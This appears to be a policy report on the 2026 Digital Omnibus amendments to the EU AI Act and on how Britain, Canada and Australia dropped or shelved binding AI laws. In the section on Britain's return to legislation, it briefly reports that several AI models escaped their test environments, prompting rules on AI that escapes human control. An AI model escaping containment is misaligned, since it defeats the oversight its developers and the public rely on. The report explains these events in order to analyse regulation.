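As of early December 2026, the Annex III duties are a year away. If the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC finish by the end of the year as planned, vendors will have eleven months to apply the standards. They would have had the same eleven months under the original timetable if the bodies had met their deadline of 31 August 2025. The postponement therefore restores the preparation time that vendors lost but adds almost none. The presumption of conformity will come later, because the Commission must first review the standards.

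Some of the Commission's guidance may come late. Its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the CV vendor must have a monitoring plan. Under the dropped trigger, the vendor might have had six months instead of three. The guidelines for makers of Annex I products are due by 1 August 2027, a year before those companies need them.

Parts of industry wanted a longer delay even before the new dates became law. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, asked for the high-risk rules to start one year after the standards are in place. Under that proposal, the rules would start only about a month after the date in the law if the standards are ready at the end of 2026, but in the middle of 2028 if the standards are six months late.

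Another postponement would need a new law. If that law took as long to pass as the omnibus, a little over eight months, the Commission would have to propose it by late March 2027 to move the Annex III date in time. Legislators could act faster on a bill that changed only the date, as they did with the sustainability rules.

### The Digital Fitness Check

The Commission may reopen the content of the rules as well as the dates. Alongside the omnibus, it began a Digital Fitness Check, a review of how the EU's digital laws work together and their combined cost to companies. It consulted the public until 11 March 2026, and the results are due in early 2027. Niestadt describes the review as the second step in the Commission's plan to simplify digital law, after the omnibus.

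A fitness check does not change the law, but the Commission can use its findings to justify a new proposal. The review is a sensible way to look for duplication, and it can also cover questions the omnibus handled in a hurry, such as which product laws actually overlap with the Act.

It is too early to judge the high-risk rules by their results because no company will have had to comply with them by early 2027.

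## Provisions that were kept, weakened or added in 2026

The Digital Omnibus changed much more in the AI Act than the start dates of the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed removing or lightening several other duties. Parliament and the Council accepted some of these cuts, reversed or softened others, and added a ban the Commission had not proposed.

| Provision | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law since 27 July 2026 | Outcome |
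|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt | Required | Not required | Required, with a shorter form | Mostly kept |
| Sensitive data for finding bias | High-risk providers, if "strictly necessary" | All providers and deployers, if "necessary" | All providers and deployers, if "strictly necessary" | Test kept, permission widened |
| AI literacy | Companies ensure a sufficient level as best they can | Commission and governments encourage companies | Companies take supporting measures, with no set level | Weakened |
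| Plan for monitoring after sale | Binding template | Guidance | Guidance with a voluntary template | Weakened |
| Small mid-caps | Same rules as large companies | Simpler documentation, lower maximum for all fines | Simpler documentation, lower maximum except for banned practices | Weakened |
| Marking of output by existing systems | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 | Delayed |
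| National sandboxes | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 | Delayed |
| AI Office supervision of AI systems | Alongside national authorities | Exclusive, with powers to be defined later | Exclusive with exceptions, with powers set out in the law | Strengthened |
| AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Added |

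Summaries of the law differ on several of these points, partly because older versions of the text still circulate. In June the European Parliament (2026) replaced the amendments it had adopted in March, and only the June text became law. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published a copy of the Act with the changes marked, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Registration of systems that providers consider exempt

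The original Act required providers to register even the Annex III systems they considered exempt from the high-risk duties. The European Commission wanted to delete this requirement, which it called a "disproportionate compliance burden" for systems that are not high-risk. That argument depends on providers having classified their systems correctly, but the register exists partly to expose those that have not.

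The final law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, deletes only two of the nine entries on the registration form. A provider no longer has to summarise its grounds for the exemption or list the countries where it sells the system. It must still identify itself, describe the system's purpose and state which condition for exemption it relies on.

Suppose a vendor claims that its hiring tool only does preparatory work for a recruiter. A journalist can find that claim in the database, but not the reasoning behind it or whether the tool is available to employers in her country. An authority can still demand the vendor's full written assessment. The Commission would also have kept the assessment, but without the database entry, an authority would have needed another way to learn that the tool existed.

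Nobody has to register an exempt system before December 2027, when the high-risk definition takes effect.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this was "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias. The Commission wanted to extend the permission to the providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, and to lower the test to "necessary". Parliament and the Council accepted the extension but kept the stricter test.

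The word "strictly" probably matters less than the dispute about it suggests, because both versions keep the Act's other conditions. A company may still use sensitive data only if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work.

A more useful correction makes all the safeguards apply to the companies that gained the permission. The Commission's clause was so badly drafted that it was unclear which ones they had to follow. The final law also limits the permission to biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A public authority that scores permit applications could rely on it, since a biased score might keep some groups from a service, but a streaming service could hardly use it to collect data on its viewers' religion just to improve its recommendations.

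The permission has also moved to a part of the Act that already applies. In its old place, it would have been postponed along with the high-risk duties, and vendors would have had no basis in the Act for testing with sensitive data until December 2027. A CV vendor may now test its tool for ethnic bias well over a year before it has to. However, the vendor must not let other parties receive or access the data. This may cause trouble for small firms because it seems to make it hard to hire an outside auditor.

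### The AI literacy duty

Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The Commission wanted to replace this requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to "encourage" such measures, which would have left companies free to do nothing.

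Under the final text, companies "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They must consider their employees' knowledge and experience, how they will use the AI and whom it will affect, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. The Commission and governments must support companies in this, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

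The omnibus therefore kept the duty but weakened it. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a German learning platform that welcomed the outcome, correctly emphasises that the duty remains mandatory. However, the old duty specified a result, a sufficient level of literacy, while the new one requires only an effort towards it. The change is smaller than it may look, since the old duty applied only "to their best extent" and so did not guarantee the result.

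A short course on how the scores work and when to distrust them would probably have satisfied the old duty for an employer with a CV-screening tool, and it should satisfy the new one. An employer that sends round a leaflet that staff don't read now has a better defence than before. From December 2027, employers that use these tools must also put a competent, trained person in charge of oversight. This is a separate and stricter duty, which the omnibus did not change.

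The compromise also undermines the Commission's savings estimate, most of which came from ending a duty that companies still have. Some companies may spend less on training under the softer wording, but the Commission assumed that the whole cost would disappear.

### Monitoring after sale

Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring how their systems perform in use. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan, and a list of what the plan must contain, by 2 February 2026. The Commission proposed issuing guidance instead, with no deadline. It argued that guidance would let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation.

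The plan remains compulsory, but Parliament and the Council agreed to drop the binding template for it. The Commission must instead include a voluntary template in its guidance and publish it by September 2027.

Flexibility has some merit, because a maker of X-ray software and a vendor of CV tools need to monitor different things. But it will also make it harder for an authority to compare plans or notice that one vendor has left out something its competitors check. Many small vendors will probably use the voluntary template anyway, because it saves them the work of designing a plan. Large companies with their own lawyers are the most likely to depart from it.

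### Relief for small mid-caps

The original Act let only small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The omnibus extends this to small mid-caps, which exceed the EU's size limits for that category but employ fewer than 750 people. The form must still cover every element of the full file, so the effect on safety depends on how much less detail the Commission requires.

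Small mid-caps also get lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the Act, their maximum used to be the higher of €15 million and 3% of yearly turnover, and it is now the lower of the two. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum has fallen from €15 million to €3 million.

The Commission wanted the same relief for banned practices, where the limits are €35 million and 7%. That would have cut this firm's maximum fine from €35 million to €7 million. Parliament and the Council kept it at €35 million. Small and medium-sized firms still have the lower maximum that the original Act gave them for every kind of breach.

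A similar correction narrowed the quality management relief for small firms. The original Act let only the very smallest companies simplify their quality management, and only if they were independent of larger ones. The European Commission proposed extending this option to all small and medium-sized firms and dropping the independence condition. The final law restores the condition, so a small subsidiary of a large group can't claim the relief.

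Parliament was more cautious than the Council about mid-caps. A table comparing the European Commission's proposal with the negotiating positions shows that Parliament wanted to extend small firms' privileges to mid-caps only "where appropriate" and without lowering protection. The Council's position lacked this qualification, but the final recital includes it.

### Marking AI output

The Commission proposed giving generative systems already on the market six extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output, but Parliament and the Council allowed four. An image generator launched in June 2026 therefore had until 2 December to add the marks, while one launched in September had to mark its images from the first day.

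Some extra time was reasonable, because adding a hidden mark to a system already in use can require changes to the model or the software around it. The Commission's date would have allowed two more months of unmarked images, mainly from the most widely used systems, because these were already on the market.

The final law also requires the Commission to assess whether following the code of practice is enough for companies to comply with the rules on machine-readable marks and deepfake disclosure. The Commission's proposal made this assessment optional and limited it to machine-readable marks.

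### Sandboxes and real-world tests

The original Act required every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox operating by 2 August 2026. Sandboxes are among the Act's main benefits for small companies. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox.

The Commission did not change the sandbox deadline, so the postponement to August 2027 came from Parliament and the Council. It gives more time to governments, not companies. Sandboxes and the Annex III duties were originally due on the same day, and sandboxes are now due at least four months before the duties apply. This is a slight improvement for vendors, but four months is still a short time to test a product, learn from the result and redesign it.

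The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority access for small companies and small mid-caps. The Commission expects it to open in 2028.

The omnibus also allows more testing of high-risk AI on real people and roads before sale, as industry wanted. For products such as cars, which have their own safety laws, the Commission had suggested voluntary agreements between itself and interested governments, with few fixed conditions. The final law gives the people involved more protection than the Commission had proposed. A government that wants to allow such tests must adopt a framework that requires a testing plan for each project and includes safeguards from the original Act, such as informed consent and a time limit, normally six months.

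### Stronger powers for the AI Office

The original Act gave the AI Office powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model. It did not say these powers were exclusive, so a company might have had to deal with the AI Office and several national authorities about the same product.

The AI Office is now the only supervisor for the providers of these systems. Its authority also covers cases where one company in a group trains the model and another sells the system, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise AI in several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and banks. They also supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

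As a result, two competing products may have different supervisors. If an American developer sells a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the tool, but a German authority supervises a rival tool that a small German firm builds on the same model. Employers that use either tool answer to their national authority.

Parliament and the Council wrote the AI Office's enforcement powers into the law, whereas the Commission had wanted to define them later in a measure of its own. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system and explain it, and make a company's promises legally binding. It can impose fines, including for breaches that the Act's own list of fines omits. To enforce an order, it can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10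 billion. If a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach, the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

Inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, even though the engineers who built the system may all be in California. The Commission also needs a platform company's consent to use what it learns under the AI Act to enforce its separate law on online platforms, or to use what it learns under that law to enforce the AI Act.

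The Commission estimated that the AI Office would also need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks. It planned to move 15 from other work and hire 38, and it put the total cost at about €7.7 million in 2027. Only five would be officials, and nearly all the others would be on contracts or on loan from national governments. The final law adds that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the article applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't guarantee any money.

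In this case simplification and stronger enforcement went together. The Commission argued that companies would rather deal with one regulator than many, and that national governments were struggling to recruit specialists. Both arguments are plausible, and a regulator that already tests a company's models should be better at judging the products built on them. But if the AI Office has too few people, no national authority can step in.

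Under the original Act, equality bodies and other national bodies that protect fundamental rights could ask companies directly for the documents the Act requires. Now they must go through the authority that supervises the company. That authority must respond without undue delay. The rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

### The ban on AI-made sexual images

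The new ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that produce realistic images, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The obvious target is "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The recitals cite the widespread use of such tools and describe the images as sexual violence, particularly against women.

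In late December 2025 and January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. This was probably the immediate trigger, since legislators were starting work on the omnibus at the time, although the recitals don't name any company.

The law prohibits a provider from selling a system in two situations, rather than banning every system that can produce a nude. Such a ban would have covered most of the industry, because almost any good image generator has that ability. The simpler situation is when the system's purpose is to make the prohibited material, as with a nudification app.

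For every other system, an authority would have to establish two things:

1. The system's design, training or features make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A general image generator offered online meets the first condition if any user can upload a photograph of a colleague, ask for a nude and get one. The company can still sell the generator if it has adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, and responding to reports of abuse. If users find a way past the filter and the company ignores complaints about it, the generator becomes illegal.

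According to the recitals, the safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This standard will rise as filters improve, so companies will have to keep theirs up to date.

Models with downloadable weights are the hardest case. A user can remove the safeguards by retraining the model on a few dozen pictures, and the law doesn't specify whether that counts as "significant technical modification". The developer also can't recall copies already downloaded. Under the recitals, the way a developer releases its model affects what corrections are reasonable, which helps open developers but leaves a gap.

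A company or public body that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system in order to make such material, so an accidental image doesn't count. The Act doesn't apply to purely personal use, so a teenager at home who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo is a matter for criminal law. The ban adds a way to act against the company that supplied the app.

The ban also covers less than the phrase "sexual images" suggests. It excludes cartoons, as well as realistic pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. It therefore doesn't cover software that puts a stranger in a bikini, even if the picture is humiliating, though other laws may apply. Police may generate abuse material for investigations where national law allows it, and testers may do so to check whether a system complies.

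Fines on small firms for banned practices are capped at the lower of the two limits, so the maximum fine for a nudification app with a turnover of €2 million is €140,000. Authorities will probably achieve more by forcing such apps off the market than by fining them. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will interpret "reasonable and adequate".

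### Why a simplification law could contain a ban

Parliament and the Council could add the new ban without a new legal basis or a separate bill, because they may change a Commission proposal and this one amended the AI Act, which already contained a list of bans. The Act also requires a regular review of its bans, and the recitals present the new ban as a response to developments since 2024.

The recitals also link the ban to the aim of simplification by saying it clarifies what providers and users have to do, "thereby addressing implementation challenges". The link is weak because the ban is a new prohibition, although a company may well prefer a written test to guessing how authorities would apply more general laws.

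Politics mattered more than this link. Both institutions wanted the ban and were already working on a bill that had to pass before August 2026, while a separate proposal would have had to start from the beginning. The Commission could in principle have withdrawn the bill if it thought the changes distorted its proposal, but it would then have lost the postponement it wanted.

### What the surviving provisions have in common

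Visible victims clearly helped the ban pass. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself can tell a newspaper or a member of Parliament, while a job applicant whom a CV tool ranked too low usually doesn't know it happened. Parliament and the Council postponed the rules meant to protect such applicants. However, the registration duty survived even though it has no visible victims either.

Low cost explains quite well why registration was kept, since the Commission estimated that abolishing it would save only €100 per company. It doesn't explain why the binding monitoring template was dropped, because the template would have cost companies little and might have saved small ones some work. It also doesn't explain why the sandboxes, which companies wanted, were delayed.

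There is only weak evidence that duties are harder to remove once they are in force. The rules for general-purpose models suggest that they are, but the literacy duty had applied for almost 18 months when the omnibus weakened it, and registration and the strict test for sensitive data were kept although they had not yet applied.

Provisions seem to have fared best when an official body defended them. On registration, literacy and sensitive data, the final law went at least part of the way towards what the EU's data protection authorities had asked for. These are only three cases, and some governments may have wanted the same changes anyway. Still, EU law requires the Commission to consult these authorities on bills that affect personal data, so legislators had their formal opinion before settling their own positions. The NGOs that opposed postponing the high-risk rules had no comparable role.

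## Britain, Canada and Australia: binding AI laws promised and then shelved

The EU had to pass a new law to postpone its high-risk duties. Britain, Canada and Australia had only promised or proposed binding AI laws, so their governments could drop them without a vote in parliament. Officials in all three countries gave economic reasons for preferring lighter rules, but Canada's bill had already died because the parliamentary session ended.

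### Britain: what Labour promised

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said in February 2024 that a statutory code would require AI companies to share test results.

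The new government repeated the promise in July 2024 in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws. According to Euronews, the King said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. He did not name a bill, and the speech's briefing notes did not describe the requirements.

This promise was much narrower than the AI Act. It would have covered companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The vendor of a CV-screening tool would have stayed under existing regulators and laws, as it had under the previous Conservative government. Competitiveness was already part of the debate. In early 2024, SCL reported, a House of Lords committee warned that Britain had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and would fall behind competitors unless it did more to promote AI's opportunities.

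### How the bill disappeared

In January 2025 the British government still agreed with a committee of MPs that AI needed its own legislation, and said it would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Seventeen months later, in a Lords debate recorded by Hansard (2026), the Labour peer Wendy Alexander was still asking when the consultation would start.

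The government moved faster on other plans, publishing the AI Opportunities Action Plan in the same week of January 2025 as its reply to the MPs. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford had written its 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The plan described Britain's light approach to regulation as an advantage over more regulated countries, and it asked regulators to report each year on how they had enabled growth through AI. It also supported continued funding for the AI Safety Institute, the government's team for testing advanced models. In a letter sending a parliamentary committee the final International AI Safety Report, Kyle (2025) described the plan as a blueprint "to accelerate growth".

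In February 2025 Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It presented this work as a way "to unleash growth". The change affected work on catastrophic risk less than the new name might suggest, because the institute still studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. But the change left discrimination, the main danger of a CV-screening tool, to other bodies.

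Next, in October 2025, the government proposed an AI Growth Lab, where companies could try AI products in real conditions while regulators temporarily eased particular requirements. Its next legislative programme went further (Prime Minister's Office, *The King's Speech 2026*, 2026). The programme contained no AI bill (Lewis Silkin, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026), but its Regulating for Growth Bill would create "sandboxing powers" across the economy. These would let companies test AI with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions, according to *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026). Government departments would also gain new powers to revise or repeal regulations they considered outdated or burdensome (Bacudo, *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*, 2026).

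Blair McDougall, a business minister, told MPs that sandboxes might speed up the use of AI in clinical trials and give makers of autonomous ships a legal framework they lack. But in less than two years, the government had gone from promising new duties for a few developers to seeking powers to relax existing duties for many companies.

A lack of parliamentary time does not explain this. Labour had a large majority and nearly two years between the two speeches, and no bill ran out of time, because Labour did not publish even a draft.

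### Britain's reasons: growth first, then access

In 2025 ministers mostly talked about growth. When an MP asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark did not say. She replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and that well-designed regulation could "fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

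In 2026 ministers began to talk more about Britain's dependence on American companies. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the fullest case at a July hearing for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had access to models before release because of a law. He added that Britain was the only other country with early access to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which it had gained by building a team whose testing the companies valued. He did not rule out a law, but asked why Britain should replace a method that worked.

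On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the models themselves if it passed a law. He opposed legally requiring independent testing before release and said no country could pass such a law on its own, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Four days earlier, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) had reported that the government would seek common safeguards through its 2027 G20 presidency before introducing its own AI legislation.

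Narayan and Reynolds worried about different losses. If a developer stopped showing models to the institute early, Britain would know less about the risks but could still use the models after release. If a developer stopped selling in Britain, companies and hospitals would lose the tools. The first loss is easier to imagine, because early access is a favour that a company can withdraw without losing sales.

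There is some evidence on whether regulation delays access to AI models. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, uses these figures to argue that regulation already slows British access. But Britain has no AI act, so something other than an AI act must explain its 7%. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, even though the EU has an AI act and stricter rules for large platforms. The gap could matter more if the delayed models are the best ones, but the figures still give little reason to expect that a narrow British law would cut the country off from new models.

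Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is also too strong. The EU has passed one, and the largest American developers still sell there. Britain has a smaller market and therefore less bargaining power, so the EU's experience does not prove that Britain could do the same. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

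### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot require

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government and has no regulatory powers. It tests the models that developers choose to give it, advises them on safeguards and shares what it learns with the national security agencies. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over the same companies.

| | AI Security Institute (Britain) | AI Office (EU), since August 2026 |
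|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Only if the developer agrees | Can require it, although lawyers dispute its powers over unreleased models |
| Documents and test results | Voluntary | Can demand them |
| Reports of serious incidents | Voluntary | The law requires them for the most capable models |
| Ordering safeguards or withdrawal | No | Yes, with withdrawal as a last resort |
| Fines | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

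If a Californian developer gives the institute a new model ten days before release and the testers get it to help with a cyberattack, they can explain the problem and suggest a remedy. The developer may fix it, postpone the release or go ahead anyway, and the institute has no power to demand more time.

Developers have voluntarily given the institute more access to their models. In 2024 reports that it could not test some models before release worried MPs, because developers had agreed to such testing at a summit in 2023, according to Computer Weekly. By July 2026 the institute had evaluated all the recent core frontier models of the three leading developers, according to Narayan. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the Lords that the institute was the only government body outside America to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing.

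The access still has limits. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan that the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it had only interim results from a shortened testing period for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. He agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop a model from going on sale. He added that it could not stop capable Chinese models with downloadable weights either, so the country also had to make itself harder to attack.

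That is a good reason to invest in defences but a weaker reason to forgo powers over American developers, because a law that covers only some dangerous models can still reduce the risk from those models.

Britain's access to AI models also depends on the American government. Byrne said at the hearing that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. Even if a British law required a company to cooperate, the American government could still refuse to allow it.

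### Britain's partial return to legislation

The government's tone changed after Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026 and several AI models escaped from their test environments. In September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling in October to agree on how far the rules should go.

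On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government said it would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with AI that escapes human control. It also said it would consider how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses.

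A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith reads the amendment much more broadly. In her account, if an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test them, and impose sanctions if it refused.

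Smith fairly objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine such wide powers. Even on her reading, the clause is narrower than the 2024 promise, because the powers would apply to a developer through an essential service that relies on its model. The clause might not cover a model that helped a member of the public make a weapon.

The amendment did not satisfy MPs. Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, require incident reports or halt a release. It recommended several kinds of legislation, among them a duty on developers to prevent harm. Less than three weeks later, Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test models before release.

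### Canada: a bill that ran out of time

The Canadian government got further than the British one. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. The act would have applied to "high-impact" AI systems in commercial use. A company responsible for one would have had to:

- assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output
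- monitor whether its safeguards worked
- keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system
- notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm

The minister could have ordered an audit or told a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for breaking the main duties could have reached C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher. For the worst offences, such as knowingly supplying a system likely to cause serious injury, the maximum would have been C$25 million or 5%, and individuals could have gone to prison.

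The original bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which the government expected to take about two years after the act passed. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed seven kinds of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose systems. The amendments would clearly have covered the vendor of a CV-screening tool.

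The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and Parliament was prorogued. Prorogation ends the session and all unfinished government bills. Members could have voted to revive the bill in the next session, but an election that April removed this option, and a new government would have had to start again. Trudeau prorogued Parliament because of a crisis in his own party, so competitiveness was not what ended the bill, although it had already spent two and a half years in Parliament.

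Many critics of the bill wanted stronger safeguards, and their objections may have slowed it. The government had not held a public consultation before introducing the bill, and First Nations representatives complained that it had not properly consulted them. The proposed AI commissioner would have had little independence, as an official in the industry department, which also promotes the AI industry. The bill did not cover federal government institutions, so it would have regulated a bank's AI but not a border agency's. It covered harm to individuals but not to communities or democratic institutions. Civil society groups asked for the act to be withdrawn or separated from the privacy bill so that legislators could rewrite it.

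### Canada's reasons for not bringing the bill back

Competitiveness became important when the next government decided what to do instead. Mark Carney's government appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. According to the Canadian Press, Solomon said in a speech that June that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit from AI. He did not rule out regulation and named privacy as a priority, but he did not plan to reintroduce the old act as a whole. He also said it was harder for Canada to act alone because the United States and China had little interest in constraints.

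In October 2025 the Canadian government consulted for a month on a new national AI strategy. It asked about research, business growth, adoption, infrastructure and skills, with safe systems and public trust as a separate theme. Safety remained on the agenda, but a strategy does not bind companies.

Several weaker protections remained after the bill lapsed. The government had published a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative systems in September 2023, and in November 2024 it set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years. The institute does research and has no power to demand models or stop a release. A 2019 directive requires federal departments to assess the effects of their own automated decisions. Privacy and human rights laws still apply to companies.

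Some provinces have gone further. Quebec requires organisations to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated and to explain it if asked. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen applicants. Ontario's rule does not require anyone to test the screening for bias.

### Australia: ten guardrails and advice to pause them

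In September 2024 Australia's industry department published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Organisations that developed or used such systems would have had to do ten things:

1. Make someone accountable for compliance.
2. Identify and reduce risks.
3. Protect the system and manage the quality of its data.
4. Test the system before use and monitor it afterwards.
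5. Let people control it or intervene.
6. Tell people about AI decisions, AI-generated content and interactions with AI.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge the outcome.
8. Share information with other companies in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that outsiders can check.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment.

Most of these correspond to high-risk duties in the AI Act, although the Australian paper was less specific. It proposed principles for deciding which uses were high-risk and suggested applying the guardrails to general-purpose models as well. It also offered three legal routes: changes to existing laws, a framework law to guide such changes, or a separate AI act for the whole economy.

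In the consultation, the Australian Human Rights Commission and the consumer group CHOICE were among those supporting mandatory rules. Business groups tended to prefer relying on existing law and wanted to avoid duplication. That November a Senate committee recommended dedicated AI legislation for high-risk uses across the economy. The government did not introduce a bill before the May 2025 election. It won, but Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed the guardrails, lost his place in the cabinet.

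The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, gave the clearest economic argument against the guardrails. It warned that poorly designed regulation could hold back investment and the use of AI. In an interim report in August 2025, it advised the government to pause work on the guardrails while it reviewed existing laws for gaps. It recommended first trying to fix any gaps by changing those laws in ways that applied to any technology, with AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

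The order makes sense because if discrimination law already forbids an employer to reject women for being women, a second ban that applies only to software adds little. The argument is weaker for duties such as testing and record-keeping, because a general ban on discrimination does not require a company to check a tool for bias before using it. The government had made a similar point in January 2024, when it concluded that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it happened.

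The Commission estimated that AI would probably add more than A$116 billion to Australia's economy over ten years. That figure covers the benefits of AI as a whole and does not show how much Australia would lose by requiring companies to test high-risk systems, though supporters of a pause could easily treat it as the amount at stake.

The National AI Plan of December 2025 adopted the Commission's main idea and dropped the ten mandatory guardrails. The government said it would build on existing, largely technology-neutral laws and let regulators deal with AI in their own fields. It promised almost A$30 million for a new AI Safety Institute to test systems, monitor risks and advise on gaps in the law. The plan gave the institute no power to order changes to a product. Australia's documented reasons were therefore economic and legal. An election and a change of minister may have made the decision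 easier, but the government had no bill that could lapse at the election, and it made its choice afterwards.

Companies can still follow voluntary guidance, which the government shortened in October 2025 from ten guardrails to six practices. Consumer, privacy, discrimination and workplace safety laws still apply. From 10 December 2026, an earlier reform of privacy law requires organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate. Like Ontario's rule, this can help a job applicant find out about a CV-screening tool but does not make the tool fairer.

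### Are existing laws and testing institutes enough?

All three governments came to rely on existing regulators for ordinary uses of AI, and each used a specialist institute for the most capable models. The case for this approach is strongest where a regulator already checks products before sale. A medicines regulator, for example, knows more about clinical evidence than a new AI agency would, and a separate AI law might only add paperwork.

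The argument for relying on existing regulators is weaker for hiring. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, told the Lords that young people were failing to reach shortlists without knowing that AI had rejected them. An equality regulator can act on a complaint, but applicants who don't know AI was involved have no reason to make one. Mark Harper, another Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator but wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common AI principles. That would keep the regulators' expertise and make it harder for any of them to ignore the problem.

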